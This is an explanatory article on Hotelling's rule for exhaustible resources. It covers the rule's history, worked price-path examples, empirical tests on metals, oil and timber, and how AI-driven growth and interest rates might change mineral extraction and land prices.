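# Hotelling's rule for exhaustible resources and its use in the economics of transformative AI

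## What Hotelling's rule says and how to work out a price path

Hotelling's rule describes how the price of an exhaustible resource changes over time. An exhaustible resource, such as oil or copper ore, has a finite stock that use depletes. In a competitive market with a known stock and known demand, the resource rent rises at the rate of interest. Resource rent, also called net price, royalty or scarcity rent, is the price of a unit minus the cost of extracting one more unit. The American statistician and economist Harold Hotelling published the argument in "The Economics of Exhaustible Resources" in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1931. Transformative AI is AI that can replace human labour widely enough to raise economic growth sharply. The rule is relevant to it because faster growth would probably change both interest rates and the demand for oil and metals, and a price path depends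 on both.

### Where the rule came from

Hotelling opened his 1931 paper with the conservation movement, which was strongest in the United States between 1890 and 1920 and wanted the state to restrain extraction. Its best-known spokesman, the forester Gifford Pinchot, warned in *The Fight for Conservation* (1910) that at current rates the country had timber for less than thirty years and anthracite coal for fifty (passage reprinted by IIED, a London research institute). Gaudet (2007), in *Natural resource economics under the rule of Hotelling*, describes Hotelling's paper as partly a reaction to such demands for regulation. Hotelling replied that a competitive market already extracts at the pace that is best for society. According to Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, this holds only if society discounts the future at the market rate of interest and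 there is no market failure such as pollution or incomplete property rights.

Hotelling's papers at Columbia University suggest that conservation was an afterthought in his work on exhaustible resources. Missemer, Gaspard and Ferreira da Cunha (2022), in *From Depreciation to Exhaustible Resources*, found no mention of the conservation movement in drafts of his introduction as late as December 1929. Five years earlier, when he had recently finished a doctorate in topology and was studying how machines lose value, Hotelling had told his employers at Stanford that "the economics of exhaustible assets" seemed to be an unexplored field. He became interested in mines through the accounting problem of how to value an asset.

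The economist Lewis Cecil Gray had already treated mining royalties as a form of rent in *Rent under the Assumption of Exhaustibility* (Gray 1914), and had examined how the interest rate affects how intensively an owner works a deposit. He reached a result similar to Hotelling's for a single mine owner. Hotelling, who does not cite Gray, worked out what happens when many owners face the same buyers and their combined sales set the price. According to Gaudet, Hotelling later said that the *Economic Journal* had rejected his paper because its mathematics were too hard. Few economists took up his work for forty years, and serious interest came only with *The Limits to Growth* in 1972 and the oil embargo of 1973.

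### The owner's choice

Think of someone who owns a unit of oil in the ground. She can extract and sell it today, collect the rent and put the money in the bank at interest rate r. Or she can leave the oil where it is and sell it next year. A machine earns its owner something by producing goods, but oil in the ground produces nothing while it sits there, so, as Gaudet points out, in the simplest case the only return on holding it is the rise in its value. She will hold it willingly only if that rise matches what the bank pays:

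rent next year = (1 + r) × rent this year

If owners expect rent to grow faster than the interest rate, they all wait. Nobody supplies oil this year, so this year's price rises until selling looks attractive again. If they expect rent to grow more slowly, they all rush to sell, which lowers this year's price and raises next year's by leaving less oil to sell. Prices stop adjusting when selling now and earning interest on the proceeds pays the same as waiting. With continuous interest, the rent at time t is R(t) = R(0)·e^(rt), where R(0) is the rent today and r is the interest rate.

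The equation gives the rate at which the price rises but not the price at which it starts. At 10 per cent interest, the price of a resource that costs nothing to extract could rise from 10 to 11, from 40 to 44 or from 80 to 88 and still satisfy the equation. Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, describes these as a family of solutions and picks out the right one by also requiring that the quantities people buy along the path exactly use up the stock. If the starting price is too low, the resource runs out early, and if it is too high, some of the resource is left over and worth nothing. Demand and the size of the stock therefore determine the starting price.

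### A two-year example

Suppose there are 100 units of a resource, which are free to extract and which nobody will have any use for after next year. Demand both this year and next is p = 100 − q, where p is the price and q is the quantity sold that year. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

An even split is a natural first guess: 50 units each year, at a price of 50 each year. But an owner who sells at 50 today has 55 next year, while an owner who waits gets 50. Owners therefore move sales forward, today's price falls, and next year's rises. To find where this ends, call today's price p₀. With free extraction the price is all rent, so next year's price is 1.1p₀. Buyers take 100 − p₀ units this year and 100 − 1.1p₀ next year, and the two must add up to 100:

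(100 − p₀) + (100 − 1.1p₀) = 100, so 2.1p₀ = 100 and p₀ = 47.62

Next year's price is 1.1 × 47.62 = 52.38. Owners sell 52.38 units this year and 47.62 next year. (The prices and quantities are the same two numbers swapped round, an accident of the figures chosen.)

Changing the stock or the demand moves both prices together and leaves the 10 per cent gap alone:

| Case | Price this year | Price next year | Sold this year | Sold next year |
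|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 100, demand p = 100 − q | 47.62 | 52.38 | 52.38 | 47.62 |
| Stock 120, same demand | 38.10 | 41.90 | 61.90 | 58.10 |
| Stock 100, demand p = 120 − q | 66.67 | 73.33 | 53.33 | 46.67 |
| Stock 200, demand p = 100 − q | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the last case, there is enough for everyone to take all they want at a price of zero, so the resource earns no rent even though it is finite.

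In the first row, a small owner who sells a unit today for 47.62 and banks the money will have 52.38 next year, the same amount the unit would sell for then. A competitive owner on this path therefore gains nothing by selling earlier or later. Anyone who advises an owner to sell now has to explain why that owner's position or knowledge differs from the market's, or why the market is not in equilibrium. Predicting that the price will be lower some day is not enough, because if all owners foresee a fall in demand, today's price has already adjusted to it.

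Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2023), in *A note on the logical inconsistency of the Hotelling Rule*, regard this indifference as a logical fault. They say the original problem was to find a company's best extraction plan at given prices, but economists answer it with a price path on which every plan is equally good. They conclude that the path is assumed, not derived, and would no longer treat it as a rule.

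The objection is right about a single company, because an owner who takes prices as given cannot tell us what prices will be. But the derivation also includes buyers. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives the missing step. Each owner would like to sell when the discounted rent peaks, but if all of them did, the price at that moment would collapse, so the only path that can last is one in which the discounted rent has no peak. In the example, demand determines that 52.38 units are sold this year. Only which owners supply them is left undetermined, as in most competitive markets. The objection does hold against deriving the rule from profit-seeking alone, because the rule also requires the market to reach equilibrium.

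### When extraction costs money

If each unit costs 20 to extract, the rule applies to the rent, which is now the price less 20, so p₁ − 20 = 1.1(p₀ − 20), where p₁ is next year's price. With the same stock and demand, the price rises from 48.57 to 51.43. Rent rises from 28.57 to 31.43, the required 10 per cent, but the price rises by only 5.9 per cent. In general, if the extraction cost c stays constant, the price grows at the rate r(1 − c/p), which is the interest rate times rent's share of the price.

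Rent's share of the price grows over time, so the price rises at an increasing rate. Nordhaus gives the example of a resource whose rent starts at 5 per cent of its price, with interest at 10 per cent. In the first decade the price rises by 8 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice. In the next four decades it rises by 19, 41, 76 and 112 per cent respectively.

Extraction costs also change, and the price can fall if they drop enough. Suppose better equipment cuts the extraction cost from 20 this year to 10 next year. The price then falls from 53.33 to 46.67, while the rent still rises by 10 per cent, from 33.33 to 36.67. A falling price alone is therefore not evidence against the rule. Gaudet notes that the price cannot keep falling for ever, because cost eventually becomes a negligible part of it and the rising rent then pushes the price up.

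Each unit extracted today makes later units more expensive to extract, because firms mine the easiest ore first and pressure in an oil field drops as oil is removed. Owners who leave a unit in the ground therefore gain from lower future costs as well as from the unit's rise in value, so they will accept a smaller rise. As a result, rent grows at less than the rate of interest and, Livernois adds, may eventually decline. Extraction stops when the next unit would cost more to extract than anyone will pay for it, which leaves some of the resource in the ground.

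### A monopolist and a backstop technology

Each extra unit a monopolist sells lowers the price of all the others, so the monopolist bases its decisions on marginal revenue, the extra income from one more unit. If demand is p = 100 − q, marginal revenue is 100 − 2q. The monopolist faces the same choice between selling now and waiting, but in its version of the rule, marginal revenue minus marginal extraction cost rises at the rate of interest.

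With 100 units of stock and free extraction, the monopolist sells 50 a year at a price of 50. Marginal revenue is zero in both years, because the monopolist would not sell more than 50 a year even from an unlimited stock. A stock of 80 is small enough to limit the monopolist's sales. Competing owners would then charge 57.14 in the first year and 62.86 in the second, while a monopolist would charge 59.52 and 60.48, with marginal revenue rising from 19.05 to 20.95. The monopolist's price starts higher and rises less, which Livernois gives as the typical pattern under imperfect competition, and more of the resource is left for the second year. This does not always happen, because the pattern depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in the quantity demanded when the price rises by one per cent. If the elasticity is the same at every price and above one, marginal revenue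 is a fixed fraction of the price. With free extraction, both then grow at the rate of interest, and the monopolist follows the competitive path.

A backstop technology is a substitute available in large supply at some cost, which caps the price of the resource. The term comes from Nordhaus, who had breeder and fusion reactors in mind. In the two-year example, if a substitute will be on sale at 50 from next year, owners can no longer get 52.38 then. Today's price therefore falls from 47.62 to 50/1.1 = 45.45, at which owners are equally willing to sell now or wait. They sell 54.55 units today and 45.45 next year, when the substitute supplies the other 4.55 units that buyers want at a price of 50.

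Nordhaus solves a longer version. Electricity users need D units a year whatever the price, and oil, free to extract, supplies them until the stock of R units runs out after T = R/D years. Nuclear power then takes over. It needs K dollars of capital per unit of output, which costs (r + δ)K a year, where δ is the rate at which the plant wears out. On the day of the switch oil must sell for exactly that much, and the price at every earlier date is the switch price discounted back:

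price of oil today = (r + δ)K · e^(−rT)

Today's price is very sensitive to the date of the switch, T, because T is in the exponent. If oil rent today is a tenth of the backstop's cost, then doubling the stock of oil, or halving the demand for it, doubles T and cuts the rent to a hundredth of the backstop's cost.

### What the rule takes for granted

All these paths assume that owners know the size of the stock and that their ownership is secure. If they sell 52.38 units this year and then 20 more are discovered, next year's price is 32.38 instead of 52.38, and everyone who waited gets 20 less per unit than expected. An owner who sees a one-in-ten chance that a government will seize the deposit within the year expects only 0.9 × 52.38 = 47.14 per unit from waiting, against 52.38 from selling now and banking the money, and so will extract as fast as possible.

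The rule also assumes that nothing limits the speed of extraction. If wells and pipelines can carry only 50 units a year, owners sell 50 units each year at a price of 50. Each owner would like to sell more in the first year but cannot, so the rent does not rise.

The hardest condition is probably foresight about demand. Suppose the price today is 40 and owners expect 44 next year. The rent is growing at 10 per cent, as the rule requires, so owners see no reason to change their plans. But buyers take 60 units at today's price, only 40 units remain, and next year's price turns out to be 60. To prevent this, someone has to add up demand along the whole price path and compare it with the stock. Nordhaus doubted that many people have the ability or the wish to do this decades ahead, and futures markets, which might do it for them, did not reach that far. He also thought that risk and taxes on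 capital push private discount rates above the rate that is best for society. In that case owners deplete the resource too fast, much as the conservationists had feared, even when they foresee everything.

Hotelling did not think the simple equation covered real mines. According to Missemer and colleagues, he stated it for an abstract asset whose only feature is that it is finite, then addressed geological complications such as rising costs in later sections of his paper. Ferreira da Cunha and Missemer (2020), in *The Hotelling Rule in Non-Renewable Resource Economics*, took up this neglected part of his work and sketched a model that adds two geological constraints to the finite stock. In their model, extraction rises and then falls, while the price falls and then rises.

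## Checking whether a resource follows the rule

Real mines and oil fields depart from the simple rule in ways that anyone can look for in advance. Four questions cover most of them:

- Is rent a large part of the price? If extraction costs make up nearly all of it, the rule governs only a sliver of the price.
- Is the stock known? Every revision of it moves the price.
- Can extraction speed up? Cairns, in a set of slides on the rule, stresses that owners must be able to move production freely across time.
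- Are new deposits or cheaper methods likely? Either can hold the price down for decades.

### The price record

In 1982 the economist Margaret Slade looked for trends in the prices of eleven metals and fuels between 1870 and 1978. Many of them bottomed out in the 1960s and rose in the 1970s. She explained this U shape by adding falling extraction costs to Hotelling's model. Later studies, which Livernois reviews, disagree about whether the prices follow this pattern. Moazzami and Anderson (1994) found it in most of the series. Berck and Roberts (1996), with thirteen more years of data, found that most of the prices had no stable trend to return to after a shock, so the upturn was no reason to expect further rises. Lee, List and Strazicich (2006) allowed for breaks in each series at dates estimated from the data. Between the breaks the prices did follow trends, but more of the trends were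 downward than upward, and only zinc came close to rising throughout.

Gaudet examined the prices of ten minerals and fuels, from starting dates between 1870 and 1920 up to 2004. None had an average yearly price change significantly different from zero. But the prices vary so much that this test could easily miss a true trend of 2 or 3 per cent a year. If yearly changes have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, their average over 134 years has a standard error of 20/√134, or 1.7 percentage points, so a trend of 10 per cent would be hard to miss. Price indices also tend to overstate inflation. When Svedberg and Tilton (2006) corrected for this, they found that the real price of copper rose between 1870 and 2000 instead of falling.

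*Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer, 2019) has the longest record, covering 65 resources from 1700 to 2018. World extraction rose from 3.3 million tonnes in 1700 to 21 billion in 2015, while real prices on average stayed flat or fell. Hotelling's simplest model, with no extraction costs and unchanging demand, predicts falling extraction and rising prices. The price average gives every resource the same weight, so coal, oil and gas count for little in it, although they make up about two thirds of the tonnage. Prices for these three fuels alone show no trend over the whole period but a clear rise since the 1970s. Schwerhoff and Stuermer attribute that rise to oil and gas and to the small number of large sellers in those markets.

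Fossil fuel prices have come closer to the rule since the Second World War. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, found that they grew by 1.3 to 2.5 per cent a year, depending on the dates chosen, while the real interest rate (the yearly return on saving after inflation) averaged 1.7 per cent. Comparing price growth with the interest rate makes sense for conventional oil because it costs little to extract, so its price is mostly a margin over cost. But oil is a risky asset, and Hassler and colleagues concede that the much higher return on shares may be the better benchmark, in which case the oil price has grown too slowly to fit the rule.

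### Why the price is a poor test

Because the rule concerns only the rent, a price can fall without breaking it. Gaudet gives a formula for a resource whose extraction cost falls at a rate α through technical progress:

growth of price = r × (rent's share of price) − α × (cost's share of price)

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, this gives:

| Rent's share of price | Price growth, constant cost | Price growth, cost falling 1% a year |
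|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | −0.70% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 3.8% |

Rent rises at exactly 5 per cent in every row. Yet if a resource starts in the top row with falling costs, its price will fall for 22 years, until rent reaches a sixth of the price, and will take about 40 years to return to its starting level. This is the U-shaped path Slade described. Livernois simulated a similar path over 100 periods, with four unexpected discoveries and some random noise, and thought an econometrician with only the first fifty or sixty periods would struggle to find any sign of the rule.

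Allowing for costs, discoveries and market power reconciles the rule with the price record, but it also makes almost any price path consistent with the theory, so price data alone cannot confirm or refute it.

### Tests of rent and of reserves

Markets seldom quote the rent itself. Researchers usually estimate the extraction cost and subtract it from the price, but the remainder also includes profits from market power and from temporary shortages of capacity. In Canadian nickel, these other profits were much larger than the scarcity rent. One company, INCO, dominated world supply from the 1950s to the 1970s and sold well above cost. Livernois reports that Ellis and Halvorsen (2002) separated scarcity rent from market-power profits and attributed most of the gap between price and cost to market power. Their estimate of the scarcity rent was about the same as that of an earlier study by Cairns,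 which put it at no more than 5 per cent of the metal's value. Canada's known nickel reserves at the time equalled about seventy years of extraction. Hart and Spiro (2011), whose abstract Giberson quotes in *Hotelling Takedown*, likewise doubt that scarcity rent is a large part of oil and coal prices.

Data from individual mines have mostly counted against the rule. Farrow (1985) used monthly records from one underground mine for 1975 to 1981 to estimate how fast its rent grew. Under the rule, rent should grow at the interest rate, but his estimates were repeatedly negative. Young (1992) found that fourteen Canadian copper mines did not fit the rule either. Slade and Thille (1997) allowed for risk and could no longer reject the rule for those mines, but they warned that their test had little statistical power.

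Miller and Upton (1985) found a way to test the rule without tracking rent over time. If the rule holds, an owner gains nothing by selling earlier or later, so a deposit is worth today's rent per barrel times the number of barrels in it. They called this the Hotelling Valuation Principle. To test it, they estimated the value of reserves from the share prices of American oil and gas companies. An extra dollar of rent per barrel should add a dollar to the value of each barrel in the ground. In their data it added about 90 cents, which was statistically indistinguishable from a dollar, but when they repeated the exercise with newer data, it added only 50 cents.

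Most later work supports the lower figure. In *Reserve asset values and the "hotelling valuation principle"*, Adelman and Watkins (1992) tested the principle on sales of Canadian oil and gas reserves and strongly rejected it. Adelman cited a rule of thumb among oil companies that a developed barrel in the ground is worth about half its net price. For gold, Cairns and Davis (1998) found 70 cents on the dollar. In *Valuing Petroleum Reserves Using Current Net Price*, Davis and Cairns (1999) showed that the Hotelling value is only an upper bound when a model includes limits on production.

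Such limits can halve a field's value. Suppose a field holds 100 barrels, the rent stays at $1 a barrel and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Falling pressure limits each year's output to a tenth of the oil still in the ground, and the first sale is a year away. The owner receives $10, then $9, then $8.10 and so on. That stream is worth $50 today, half the Hotelling value of $100. The field would be worth the full $100 only if the rent rose by 10 per cent a year.

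The rule's best result comes from old-growth timber, which takes centuries to grow and so is exhaustible in practice. In the Pacific Northwest of the United States, logging companies bid at public auctions for the right to cut old-growth trees. The winning bid is the price of a standing tree, which is the rent, so researchers can observe the rent directly instead of estimating it. *A test of the Hotelling rule using old-growth timber data* (Livernois, Thille and Zhang, 2006) adjusted the rule for the value of the land under the trees and could not reject it in several versions of the test. The bids implied a plausible interest rate of 8.6 per cent, but they varied so much that the test could have missed a sizeable departure from the rule. An earlier test on old-growth redwood, *Adjusting Prices for Volume*, rejected the pure form of the theory because the net price per unit depended on the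 volume sold.

*Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (Ekeland, Schlenker and colleagues, 2022) explains that timber follows the rule better because people can measure the remaining forest fairly precisely and nobody is going to discover more of it.

### Oil wells and pressure

Oil departs from the rule because the rate at which it flows from a drilled well depends on the pressure underground. *Hotelling under Pressure* (Anderson, Kellogg and Salant, 2018) builds this into Hotelling's model. In Texas from 1990 onwards, the oil price moved sharply, but output from existing wells hardly responded and fell by roughly 10 per cent a year. The number of new wells and the daily cost of hiring a drilling rig did rise and fall with the price. In AREC's *Hotelling Under Pressure* (2018), an article for his department at the University of Maryland, Salant compares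 the oil's owner to someone with a limited number of shaken soda cans. She chooses when to open each can, but the soda then sprays out at a rate that depends on the pressure inside.

In 1998–99 the oil price was very low, and futures prices implied that it would rise faster than the rate of interest. Owners could have stopped pumping and waited, as the simple rule implies they should have, but they carried on. NBER's *Oil Prices and Production* (2014), a summary of an earlier version of the study, explains that an owner who holds oil back can recover it only gradually over the remaining life of the well, not all at once when the price peaks.

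If the owner of the 100-barrel field holds back one barrel this year, she can sell an extra tenth of a barrel next year, a little less the year after, and so on. At 10 per cent interest, those extra sales are worth as much today as half a barrel at next year's rent. Waiting therefore pays only if the rent at least doubles within a year and stays there, whereas under the simple rule a rise of just over 10 per cent would be enough.

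Hotelling's logic still applies to the decision to drill. The owner of an undrilled site compares the profit from drilling now with the profit from drilling later. In equilibrium, the value of a new well's output, minus the cost of drilling, follows a modified version of the rule. The model also explains why output in a new oil region first rises, as wells accumulate, and then peaks and declines. In the simple model, output falls from the start when the price is constant.

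*Is Hotelling's rule relevant to domestic oil production?* (1998) points the other way. It used quarterly data from seven fields in Montana and strongly rejected the hypothesis that output from established fields does not depend on the price. Even a small response can be enough to reject a response of exactly zero, so the Montana and Texas results may not conflict. Still, it is safer to assume that existing wells respond a little than not at all.

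### What the repairs to the theory predict

Exploration can keep the observed price flat even when owners on average expect it to rise at the rate of interest. Suppose the price is 100, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the last unexplored area will turn out to be empty this year, which would send the price to 150. Otherwise the price stays at 100. The expected price is 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 100 = 105, as the rule requires, but the price does not move in nine cases out of ten. Ekeland and colleagues proved a general version of this. As long as some area remains unexplored, the average price rises by no more than the rate of interest, and the price jumps when exploration ends without enough new reserves. The oil industry has not reached the end of exploration. World reserves were equal to 30 years of production in 1980 and 50 years in 2019.

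Technical progress in extraction lowers costs while depletion raises them, so their combined effect on the price depends on which is stronger. Livernois cites an estimate by Cuddington and Moss (2001) that the cost of finding natural gas would have risen by 22 per cent a year without new technology, but it rose by 2.7 per cent. Lin and Wagner (2007) extended Slade's model to allow the two forces to cancel out, which gives a constant price. Using data on several minerals from 1970 to 2004, they could not reject the hypothesis that the two forces cancel exactly.

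Schwerhoff and Stuermer offer a reason why this might continue. Poorer ores need new technology, but in their model the quantity of ore grows exponentially as its grade falls, enough to offset the extra difficulty. The long-run price is then constant and covers only the costs of extraction and invention. At the current rate of mining, the copper in the Earth's crust would last about 77 million years, and known reserves would last 40. Most of that copper is in rock that is too expensive to mine today, so the prediction depends on invention always keeping pace with the decline in ore grades.

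Hart (2016), in *Non-renewable resources in the long run*, expects that technical progress will eventually stop holding down extraction costs. At first, it makes miners more productive but also raises their wages, so a tonne of metal costs about the same to extract. Later, the remaining ore becomes harder to reach, and both cost and rent rise. In his model, the price of copper falls slowly and includes very little rent until about 2050. The price then rises, and rent moves towards 40 per cent of it. For oil, rent reaches about 20 per cent of the price from around 2030. Hart disagrees with Schwerhoff and Stuermer about what lies below the ores that companies mine today, and three centuries of flat prices are consistent with both accounts.

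Hassler and colleagues look at the buyers instead. In the short run, factories and vehicles need nearly fixed amounts of fuel, so a small change in supply moves the price sharply. Over longer periods, scarcity gives companies a reason to invent ways of using less fuel, which keeps spending on it at a fairly stable share of output. If that share is constant, the price grows at the rate of output growth minus the rate of growth in fuel use. With output growing by 3 per cent and fuel use by 1 per cent, for example, the price rises by 2 per cent. Fuel use can increase for a long time before depletion forces it down, and from then on the price rises faster than output. This innovation changes demand but not the owner's choice between selling and waiting, so it is compatible with Hotelling's rule.

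### Where the simple rule fits

Old-growth timber suits the simple rule best, because the stock is visible and auctions reveal the rent. Among minerals, oil that costs little to extract comes closest. Its price is far above its extraction cost, but some of that gap comes from market power, and reserves have kept growing. Owners can also raise output substantially only by drilling, so the rule is more useful for deciding when to develop an oil field than for predicting how much existing wells will produce.

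Hotelling's rule is a poor guide to copper and nickel prices over the next few decades. Scarcity rent is probably too small a part of those prices, and a forecaster would do better to study ore grades and mining technology. Livernois thinks scarcity rent may have been the least important influence on resource prices so far. He would still keep the rule in economic models, because some version of it follows whenever owners look ahead and try to get the most from what they own. If so, the rule can help show how a change in interest rates or expected demand would push an owner's decision, even when it cannot forecast the resource's price.

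## Applying the rule to minerals and land when AI raises growth and interest rates

If AI speeds up economic growth, interest rates and demand for minerals would probably both rise. A higher interest rate gives mineral owners a reason to extract now and invest the proceeds, while growing demand gives them a reason to wait. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how much the interest rate rises for each extra percentage point of growth.

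### How much faster growth would raise interest rates

Economists usually start from the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is later. The term θ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and if θ is 2, a quarter as much. People who expect to be far richer later have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest.

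*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this to AI. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, growth of 1 per cent gives an interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. A risk of human extinction would also raise the rate, because people save less for a future they may not live to see. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

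The value of θ is uncertain, and economists commonly use values from 0.5 to 5. Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of ten-year growth in many countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, rates rose by about half a point on average, which implies a θ of about 0.5. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes, and they were far smaller than a jump to 30 per cent growth. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save as a precaution. In the simplest version, the reduction is ½θ² times the variance of growth, so if θ is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate is 8 points lower.

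The interest rate can also be derived from production. In the simplest model in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), machines can do all human work, including building more machines. The interest rate then equals the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year, net of wear. If a robot factory can build three tenths of a copy of itself each year, lenders can earn 30 per cent a year, however patient they are. Because production sets the interest rate, the Ramsey rule determines only how fast consumption grows.

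Other economists doubt that faster growth must raise rates. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), observed that real returns seem to have fallen over the centuries despite bursts of high productivity. Chow and colleagues reply that part of this fall probably reflects safer government debt. Nicholas Decker, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that better goods could make a future dollar more valuable, which would encourage saving. Chow and colleagues accept Philip Trammell's similar argument as an exception to their own. If new goods keep appearing, he argues, extra consumption may never lose its value, and θ is then close to zero.

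Cowen also expected AI to make some prices fall much faster than others, which makes it harder to say what the real interest rate is. Suppose a one-year loan pays 5 per cent in dollars while the price of computing falls by 40 per cent. The lender can then buy 75 per cent more computing than a year earlier (1.05/0.6 = 1.75). If the price of haircuts rises by 10 per cent, the lender can buy 4.5 per cent fewer haircuts. Trammell made a related point about output when he told Epoch AI, a research group, that real GDP "is not a quantity". Hotelling's rule still works, provided the rent and the interest rate are measured in the same units. A resource rent that rises by 5 per cent in dollars also rises by 75 per cent in units of computing, matching the loan's return in both units.

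### What markets and models suggest

Bond yields have so far moved in the opposite direction from what the Ramsey argument predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates on which leading companies released AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The evidence is stronger for the three weeks on either side of a release than for the six weeks on either side.

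In the simplest asset-pricing model, each release would have cut either expected consumption growth by 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. One is that AI enriches wealthy households, who save much of their gains and buy safe bonds. Another, from Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. But the cost of insuring against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against that explanation.

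Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields moved the other way after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The combined effect of AI news may therefore be small. Spending on data centres also pushes interest rates up, but weaker housing investment offsets this for now, according to Horwich (2026) in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* These movements are too small to show what rates would be if growth reached 20 per cent.

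Estimates of how much AI raises interest rates vary widely between models, even those built by the same economist. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI takes over human jobs, and the income from those jobs goes to households in proportion to their wealth when AI arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, against about 3 per cent if wealth gives no such advantage. Thirty-year rates rise to about 12 per cent, against 6 or 7. But households in the model initially save around 80 per cent of output, which Maresca calls extreme, so the size of the effect is doubtful.

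A later paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), finds the opposite for safe bonds. In the paper, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6 to over 20 percentage points. AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving determines bond prices may lose wage income.

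The owner of a mineral deposit should use the return on assets of similar risk as the interest rate in Hotelling's rule. If demand for the mineral rises and falls with the AI boom, the deposit is more like a share than a government bond. In Maresca's later model, its rent would then have to rise by over 20 per cent a year on average, even with bond yields near zero. Low bond yields therefore do not show that owners will be willing to delay extraction.

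### Minerals: higher interest against growing demand

The two-year example, with 100 units that are free to extract, shows both effects. Demand this year is p = 100 − q in every case:

| Interest rate | Demand next year | Price this year | Price next year | Sold this year | Sold next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | p = 100 − q | 47.62 | 52.38 | 52.38 | 47.62 |
| 50% | p = 100 − q | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
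| 50% | p = 119.05 − q | 47.62 | 71.43 | 52.38 | 47.62 |
| 50% | p = 200 − q | 80 | 120 | 20 | 80 |

Raising the interest rate to 50 per cent speeds up extraction if demand stays the same. But if the most that any buyer would pay next year rises by 19 per cent, from 100 to 119.05, this year's price and sales are the same as before the rate rose. If that maximum doubles instead, owners sell only 20 units this year.

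For a longer horizon, suppose that demand at any given price grows at rate n and that the price elasticity is always ε. With free extraction, the price rises at rate r, which reduces sales by εr a year, while growing demand adds n. Sales therefore shrink at rate εr − n. A flow that starts at q and shrinks for ever at rate x adds up to q/x, and this total must equal the remaining stock. So:

share of the remaining stock extracted each year = εr − n

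With an interest rate of 5 per cent, an elasticity of 1 and demand growth of 2 per cent, owners extract 3 per cent of what is left each year.

A useful special case is a mineral on which buyers always spend the same share of output, roughly as Hassler and colleagues found for fossil fuels over long periods. The elasticity is then 1, and demand grows as fast as output. If output and consumption per person also grow at the same rate, n = g, and the Ramsey rule turns the formula into ρ + (θ − 1)g. With ρ at 1 per cent:

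| θ | Growth | Interest rate | Share extracted each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 20% | 41% | 21% |

When θ is 1, the higher interest rate and the growing demand cancel, so faster growth does not change the pace of extraction. When θ is 2, the interest rate rises by two points for every point of growth, so owners extract faster. If they learn today that growth will be 20 per cent instead of 2, extraction jumps sevenfold and the price falls to a seventh of its old level. The price then rises by 41 per cent a year and, with continuous compounding, overtakes what it would have been without AI after about five and a half years.

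The result also depends on how buyers respond to the price. If demand still grows with output but its price elasticity, ε, is not 1, owners extract a share ερ + (εθ − 1)g of the stock each year. Faster growth speeds up extraction only if εθ is greater than 1. With ε at 0.5 and θ at 2, owners extract 0.5 per cent of the stock each year at any growth rate.

With an elasticity of 1 and θ at 0.5, close to Chow and colleagues' estimate, growth of 20 per cent gives a share of minus 9 per cent, which is impossible. Spending on the mineral would grow faster than the interest rate for ever, and an owner would always gain by waiting. The calculation must therefore include a date when growth slows, and today's price depends heavily on that date.

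Real mines would respond less than these figures imply. They cannot raise output sevenfold at once, and higher interest rates make the capital for new mines more expensive. For equipment that wears out at 5 per cent a year, the yearly cost rises from 10 per cent of the purchase price at an interest rate of 5 per cent to 46 per cent at a rate of 41 per cent. Unless AI makes the equipment much cheaper, this slows the increase in extraction. For a metal such as nickel, eliminating the entire scarcity rent would lower the price by only about 5 per cent.

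### Land: a yearly income and a price

Hotelling's rule does not apply to land, because using land does not deplete it. An owner who lets a field this year can let it again next year. The return on land therefore has two parts, the yearly land rent and the rise in the land's price. If both the land rent and the price grow at a steady rate, the two parts add up to the interest rate when:

price of land = yearly land rent / (r − growth of land rent)

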